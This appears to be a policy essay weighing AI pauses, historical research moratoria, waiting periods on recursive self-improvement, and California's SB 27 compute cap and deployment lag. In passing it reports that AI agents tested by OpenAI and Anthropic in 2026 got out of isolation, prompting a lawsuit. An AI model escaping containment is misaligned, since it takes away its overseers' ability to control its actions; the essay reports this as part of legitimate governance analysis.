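A country that paused alone would soon lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, others would catch up in perhaps two years. They expect most countries to follow if the two leaders agree, with help from sanctions and offers of access to permitted AI. That seems plausible for small countries that depend on imported chips, but sanctions have often failed to change the behavior of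 determined governments. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the model for their proposed agreement, and built nuclear weapons, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Disrupting a violator's project, the last resort, would be very dangerous if the violator had nuclear weapons. Attacking a data center by mistake could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent. If a government lost chips by accident, it would have to persuade its rival that it wasn't using them in secret, and both sides would have little time to decide what to do.

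Still, some of these objections count against regulation too. A rival that would cheat on a ban would probably also cheat on an agreement to test its models, and that violation would be harder to detect. If international limits are impossible, that is a reason to favor national rules or staying ahead in the race, but not much of a reason to favor international safety standards over a pause.

### Ending the ban

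Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment research has a multi-year record of solving problems, experts agree that its methods work on superintelligence, governments can prevent misuse, and a globally monitored project can proceed carefully. These aims are sensible, but they would make poor legal tests. Requiring experts to agree would let stubborn ones keep the restrictions in place, and nobody can show that a method works on a superintelligence without having one to study.

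A ban with a fixed end date would be clearer, but companies could prepare for its end. If chipmakers doubled the world's stock of AI chips each year during a three-year ban, labs would have eight times as much computing power when it ended. They could then make much of the delayed progress quickly, at the time when safety staff most needed to see each step. To reduce this jump, a government could restrict new chips during the ban or raise the training limit in stages.

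A long halt would also delay medicines and other benefits of AI, and an authoritarian government could exploit the powers to track researchers and inspect computers. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they think a company or government with its own superintelligence would have far more power over everyone else than those powers would give. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is, and on whether the state would ever give the powers back.

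### What earlier pauses produced

Governments and scientists have paused dangerous research before. The last column of the table shows how many months passed between the start of each pause and the first lasting rules.

| Research | Pause | Lasting rules | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 to February 1975 | US guidelines, June 1976 | 23 |
| Gain-of-function research on viruses | October 2014 to December 2017 | US review framework, December 2017 | 38 |
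| Nuclear weapons tests | November 1958 to September 1961 | Partial test ban in force, October 1963 | 59 |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. These included experiments such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and recommended that most of the work restart, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976, then relaxed them as the feared harms did not appear.

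This is the best example of a pause that led to rules, though the rules applied only to federally funded researchers. Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976, and passed its own law just seven months later.

The comparison with AI is weakest in the scientists' motives. Berg's colleagues mostly worked at universities and lost little by waiting a few months, while an AI lab that waits may lose its investors and its lead. Biologists could also keep the dangerous organisms in sealed laboratories while they studied them. AI companies can isolate a model, but the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in 2026 got out of isolation.

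Gain-of-function research can make a virus more dangerous or easier to spread. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal money for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. NIH later let some projects continue. In December 2017 the government adopted a framework for reviewing risky proposals and lifted the pause the same day.

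This pause lasted until the rules were ready because the government controlled the money and had set no end date. But the rules depended on whether officials "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would create a dangerous virus, and in 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that they didn't explain how to decide that. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for such dangerous work. Frontier AI labs mostly use private money, so the government can't pause them by withholding grants. It would also have the same trouble defining dangerous research.

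The nuclear test moratorium resembles an AI treaty most closely because it involved rival states. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they could not agree on inspections. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and two months later exploded the largest bomb ever built.

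The treaty came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides. Negotiators finished the text in under two weeks in July 1963, after almost five years of failed talks. They succeeded by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes without inspections. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout from testing, but the arms race continued, with tests carried out underground.

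An AI agreement could follow the same path, banning huge training runs that other countries can detect but not experiments inside labs. That might be better than nothing, but it wouldn't cover automated AI research. Even the fastest of these pauses took almost two years to produce lasting rules, almost four times the six months that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. A pause meant to last until there are rules should therefore end when the rules take effect, with regular votes to stop officials from delaying the rules forever.

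### Waiting periods

A government can also slow AI research without stopping it. One of the five principles in Amodei's outline for a law is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the meantime, it could study the new model and would keep doing research with older ones. Amodei also discusses a waiting period among the steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily, which the company hopes to formalize. Until a law requires the wait, Anthropic can drop it, as it dropped its promise to pause.

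At first a waiting period would have a modest effect, because the lab would just have a slightly worse AI assistant. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a model two or three months older can handle tasks about 60–70% as long.

The effect grows as research speeds up. Suppose automated researchers could produce a new generation of AI every month, each much better at building the next. They would go through 12 generations in a year, but only three or four if each generation had to wait two or three months before it could help with research. A waiting period therefore works best against the runaway loop that worries Amodei most, but people would have to use the wait to look for problems and have the power to extend it if they found any.

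The law also needs to specify when the waiting period starts. If it started when training first ended, a developer could keep improving the model during the wait and then use a version nobody had examined. If every change restarted the period, the developer would have to leave the model unchanged until the wait ended. An inspector can check this fairly easily by comparing copies of the weights, but the comparison wouldn't show whether a researcher had secretly asked the new model for advice.

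### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. Lifland and colleagues have written the most detailed analysis of it so far. They strongly support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of its co-sponsors, so their criticisms are more informative than their praise.

From April 1, 2027, the bill would impose two limits on "very large frontier developers". A cap would restrict the share of its computing power that a developer could use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. A deployment lag would work like Amodei's waiting period. For a set time after last changing a model's weights, a developer could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate research or use its ideas to improve training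 methods. The bill doesn't yet give the size of the cap or the length of the lag.

The cap should have a quicker effect because experiments need chips now. Its weakness is that it limits a share of something that keeps growing. If research speed depends on computing power, the delay is roughly:

delay = time for the company's computing power to double × log2(old research share ÷ cap)

Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing power for research, and its total computing power doubles every year. Capping research at 30% of the total would delay the company by 12 months, the time it needs to regain the research computing it had before the cap. A 45% cap would delay it by about five months. Lifland and colleagues hope the whole bill might gain a year or so, which they call quite optimistic.

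The exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could undo much of this. Because training methods improve so fast, Lifland and colleagues think a new exempt model can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would leave available. A lab could do its research with the new, smaller model, and the lag would barely slow it down. The lab might avoid the cap in the same way. The $1 billion threshold for a "very large" developer also counts only research on models that aren't exempt, so a lab that switched to exempt models might no longer be covered by the law at all.

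Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would give inspectors far more models to follow, but only at a few rich companies, so it wouldn't burden start-ups. A lab could still let a start-up do the research. Start-ups could use the big labs' newest models without a lag, and their discoveries might reach the labs.

Checking the cap would be difficult too. Developers would publish monthly reports on their computing, but each could choose how to measure it and could assign chips to different jobs to make research look as small as possible. Independent verification would not start until October 2028, and the regulator could not audit the figures before then. AB 1, a companion bill, might help, because it would place state-assigned evaluators at large developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It would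 also let the state's emergency office order a company to suspend training.

The penalties are stronger than those in SB 53. A company could owe up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of each violation. Lawmakers haven't chosen the percentage, but at 0.1%, a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $50 million a day per violation. Only the attorney general could sue, but the current one, Rob Bonta, supports the bill, and in November he sued OpenAI over the escape of its agents, about four months after the company disclosed the escape.

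Bonta would need evidence and a law in force. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislative session starts in earnest on January 4. That leaves less than three months before the limits are due to apply. A California law normally takes effect the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. Without that majority, the limits would probably start in January 2028, eight months after Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher. The new governor, Xavier Becerra, whose predecessor vetoed SB 1047, must also sign the bill.

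Most early reactions to SB 27 came from people who favor a slowdown, including some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The clearest doubts in Mowshowitz's survey come from Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who likes other parts of the bill but worries about limiting research to a share of a company's computing power. Such a limit would allow the most research to whoever owns the most chips, and a company could raise its research budget by selling more AI.

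The cost of compliance would fall on companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research, so David Sacks's concern about how slowdowns affect small firms has little force here. His warning that rivals would catch up is much harder to answer. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the American lead was about six months. If that is right, and the bill gained the year its supporters hope for, Chinese labs could catch up before the year was over. Lifland and colleagues want to use that time to win federal and international limits, so the bill's value depends heavily on whether those limits are agreed.
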